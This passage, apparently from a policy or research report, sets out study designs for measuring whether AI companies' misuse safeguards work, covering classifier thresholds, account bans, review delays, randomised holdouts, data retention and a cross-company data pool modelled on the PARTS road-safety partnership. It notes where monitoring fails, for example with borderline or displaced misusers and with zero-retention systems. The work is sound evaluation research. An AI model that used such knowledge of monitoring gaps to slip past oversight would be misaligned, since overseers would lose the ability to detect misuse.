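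The most serious limitation is that borderline requests mostly come from people with ambiguous or innocent purposes. If 20,000 accounts fall close to the threshold on each side and one in 1,000 belongs to a misuser, each side has 20 misusers, fewer than half of the 46 cases needed to detect a halving. The design therefore suits common violations, and a developer can use it to decide whether to move the threshold slightly. It provides almost no information about people whose requests score far above the threshold.

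### Monitoring, bans and delays in review

A study of monitoring has to measure what the same person does after the review. If a developer bans accounts after a fixed number of strikes, or above some risk score, it can compare accounts just over the threshold with accounts just under it. But a banned account sends no further requests, so tracking only the original account would make every ban look 100% effective. The developer has to look for the person's new accounts, for example through payment details or devices.

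Delays in review offer another comparison. *Content Removal as a Moderation Strategy* (Srinivasan, Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues, 2019) used these delays to study ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum for civil argument where volunteers remove comments that break the rules. A simple time series misleads here because users broke the rules more and more often up to the comment that moderators removed, and they might have calmed down afterwards without any intervention.

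In about 40% of cases, moderators took more than two hours to remove a rule-breaking comment, and some users kept posting before the removal. The researchers compared each user's last comment before the removal with the first one after it, and subtracted the change over the same period for a matched user whose rule-breaking comment was still up. This gave 775 matched pairs for comments in other discussions and 1,139 for comments in the same discussion. In both groups, removal reduced rule-breaking in the user's next comment. Swearing also fell in the simple time series, but there was no sign in the matched comparison that removal was the cause. The study covers only users who stayed, and users whose comments were removed left the forum somewhat more often than others.

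AI companies often review flagged accounts in a queue, so similar accounts can be banned at different times. If software flags two similar accounts on Monday, and a reviewer bans one that day and the other on Thursday, comparing the two users' misuse between those days gives an estimate of the ban's effect. The main threat to this estimate is that reviewers take the most alarming cases first. Reviewing cases of equal priority in random order would solve this without adding to the backlog.

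This design misses any effect a ban has after the second account is also banned, such as driving people away for good. On Wikipedia, according to *Trajectories of Blocked Community Members* (2019), longer temporary blocks led more people to leave but had no apparent effect on repeat offending among those who came back. Repeat offending was much lower when a moderator later shortened the block. The paper suggests that users may then see the system as fairer, though moderators may also have shortened the blocks of people who were less likely to reoffend.

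None of these comparisons captures deterrence, because people who never attempt misuse because they expect a ban are missing from both groups. To detect deterrence, a developer would need groups with different beliefs about monitoring, which it could create by announcing in one country before another that it reports users to the police. Even then, its logs would not distinguish people who were deterred from people who moved to another service. Monitoring studies can therefore estimate an effect per user only among people who were not deterred.

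### Random assignment for minor misuse

The cleanest design is a randomised holdout, in which the developer leaves a small random share of accounts without a safeguard. Randomisation prevents selection, timing and unrecorded differences between users from biasing the comparison, though chance differences remain. The developer can't do this for serious misuse, but could consider it for problems such as spam or fake product reviews.

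The holdout would not need many accounts. If the guarded group is very large, nearly all the uncertainty comes from the holdout, which needs about 23 misusing accounts to detect a halving of misuse and 176 to detect a fall of a fifth. If one account in 1,000 writes spam in a given month, the holdout needs 23,000 or 176,000 accounts, respectively, for one month. The study has to count accounts rather than messages because one spammer may send thousands of messages.

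The holdout would directly estimate the effect per user on spam. It would be more valuable as a check on the other designs, much as PARTS used odometer readings to check its control crashes. If the developer also ran a threshold comparison and a staged rollout on spam, and both gave estimates similar to the holdout's, their results would be more credible for misuse where nobody can run a randomised trial. Those results would still be uncertain, because a person planning an attack is likely to persist longer than a spammer. The holdout also would not settle how much misuse is displaced or deterred.

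The ethical objection to randomly withholding a safeguard is that most of the harm falls on third parties. Unlike patients in a drug trial, the people who receive the spam have not agreed to take part. Asking users for consent would tell the spammers that nothing is blocking them. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues argue that on social media an unmoderated group can post content that harms others, and that malicious users could exploit the randomisation. Srinivasan and colleagues declined to randomise removals partly because they did not want to disrupt a forum that worked well.

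The law also limits which harms can be studied with a holdout. A company cannot run one for content that is illegal to produce, such as sexual images of children. Even for milder content, a document showing that the company deliberately withheld safeguards from some users could weaken its defense in a lawsuit from someone those users harmed.

Much of this objection disappears if the trial adds protection instead of removing it. A developer can apply a new classifier to a random half of accounts for a month before launching it for everyone, and the other half is no worse off than before. It can also randomize blocking within a narrow band of classifier scores where reviewers disagree. These designs answer narrower questions, but a company could probably defend them.

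### The records a developer would have to keep

All of these designs require knowing which safeguard was running, where and when. *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (2026) describes a gateway that passes a company's requests to AI models from several vendors and keeps such a record. The gateway permanently logs each policy change and shows administrators both the version they saved and the version in force. Evaluators need the version in force, because a safeguard that a company has adopted may not be running everywhere, as was the case on Anthropic's contractor platforms.

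The grader also has to stay the same throughout the comparison. Williams and colleagues froze the instructions to their graders before a release and ran the same graders on real traffic afterwards. A developer that changes its grader has to rescore its old logs, which it can do only if it kept them. Even with a fixed grader, the results still need the usual correction for detection errors.

Data retention is the hardest requirement, because many business customers want the developer to keep nothing. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) explains that checking each request and then discarding it is not enough, because the most sophisticated misuse can spread over many sessions and accounts. Anthropic therefore began keeping data for 30 days, starting with Claude Fable 5. After customers in regulated industries objected, the company designed a system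 in which each customer stores the conversations in its own cloud account. Automated software looks for patterns there and sends flags to the customer.

*Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Anthropic's monitoring system entered public beta in November. Neither Anthropic's staff nor the cloud provider's can read the conversations, and the case files the system creates contain no prompts or answers. *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (Axios, 2026) reports that OpenAI is testing a similar system that would send the company only a narrow safety signal.

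This may work well for catching attackers, but it is bad for measurement. Nobody at the developer can check whether a flag was right, and most flags for rare misuse are wrong. Nobody can replay the requests or rescore them with a new classifier either. The customer's security team could partly fill the gap by reporting how many flags it confirmed and how many it dismissed.

Changes in who keeps data can also look like changes in misuse. Anthropic let eligible customers use Fable 5 and 5.1 with no data retention until the new system was ready. If these customers had accounted for half of the misuse Anthropic detected, the count in its own logs could have halved with no change in behaviour. The dated record therefore has to cover changes in retention as well as in safeguards.

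### PARTS as a model for sharing data

A single AI company's records cannot show where people go after the company blocks them. Carmakers' arrangement for pooling data is a useful precedent for AI companies, although carmakers had a different reason to pool, because few of them sell enough cars with a given feature to measure small effects.

NHTSA and MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, convened PARTS in 2018, modelling it on a programme through which US airlines and their regulator had shared safety data since 2007. By 2025 it had 11 manufacturers with nearly 80% of the US market, according to PARTS's *Partnering to Advance Traffic Safety* (2025). Each manufacturer sends its vehicle data to MITRE for analysis. All members get the combined results, and each privately sees how its own cars compare. The government never sees an individual company's data.

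*Real-World Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2020 Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (Aukema, Berman and colleagues) describes the safeguards on the data MITRE pools from manufacturers. Binding agreements specify what MITRE may do with the data, no partner can view the pooled records, and at least three manufacturers must contribute to any result. MITRE also had to do considerable work to translate each company's feature names into common definitions.

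The companies keep a lot of control. NHTSA's *Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety* says that each member has one vote, all must agree to a project, and any of them can leave at any time. The federal transport department pays for everything. A General Motors employee co-chaired the group that set the methods for PARTS's study of injury crashes, and staff from rival carmakers contributed. These rules probably explain why competitors joined, but they also let a single company veto an unwelcome study and prevent buyers from finding out whose brakes work best. Tesla and the German manufacturers are not members.

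An AI equivalent of PARTS would need a similar neutral body and common definitions of misuse and of a block. In PARTS, the police supply the crash records, so no carmaker can influence how many crashes its cars appear to have, whereas AI developers would supply both the safeguard data and the misuse counts. The neutral body would therefore need to run the same grader on every company's conversations, probably inside each company's own systems for privacy, and receive only the totals. It should also be able to send unannounced test requests and check that they appear in the companies' records.

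The small number of developers is another difficulty. *Exstill* names Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as the leading laboratories that have described how they screen traffic. With only three, a rule like that of PARTS would require all of them to take part in every result. Attackers could also learn from published figures which kinds of misuse the safeguards handle worst, so the body might have to share some results only with its members and the government.

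The main benefit would be measuring displacement. If each company converted banned users' phone numbers and payment details into codes in the same way, the neutral body could count how many reappeared at other companies, without learning who they were, and check whether they got help there. This would supply the two missing numbers in the displacement formula, the share of blocked people who move and their success after moving, at least for people who reuse their details. Privacy and competition law might prevent this, and the data would still miss people who switch to open-weight models.

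### The designs side by side

| Safeguard and comparison | Unit | Outcome | Main threat | What it can estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training: replay through versions with and without it | Request | Harmful answer | Users ask different things after the change | Per attempt |
| Classifier: log-only mode | Request | Harmful help that blocking would have stopped | Nobody has reacted to a block yet | Per attempt |
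| Classifier: scores just above and below the threshold | Account | Harmful help in the following month | Borderline requests rarely come from serious misusers | Per user, near the threshold |
| Classifier: staged rollout in random order | Linked accounts, or region | Completed misuse | People move to accounts or regions not yet covered | Per user, or on the platform if by region |
| Monitoring: random order of review | Account, linked to the person's others | Misuse while one person is banned and the other is not | New accounts that nobody links | Per user, without deterrence |
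| Any safeguard, minor misuse only: randomised holdout | Account | Accounts with completed misuse | One person with accounts in both groups | Per user |
| Any safeguard: matching blocked users across companies | Person | Harmful help from any member company | Changed details and open-weight models | Part of the effect in the world |
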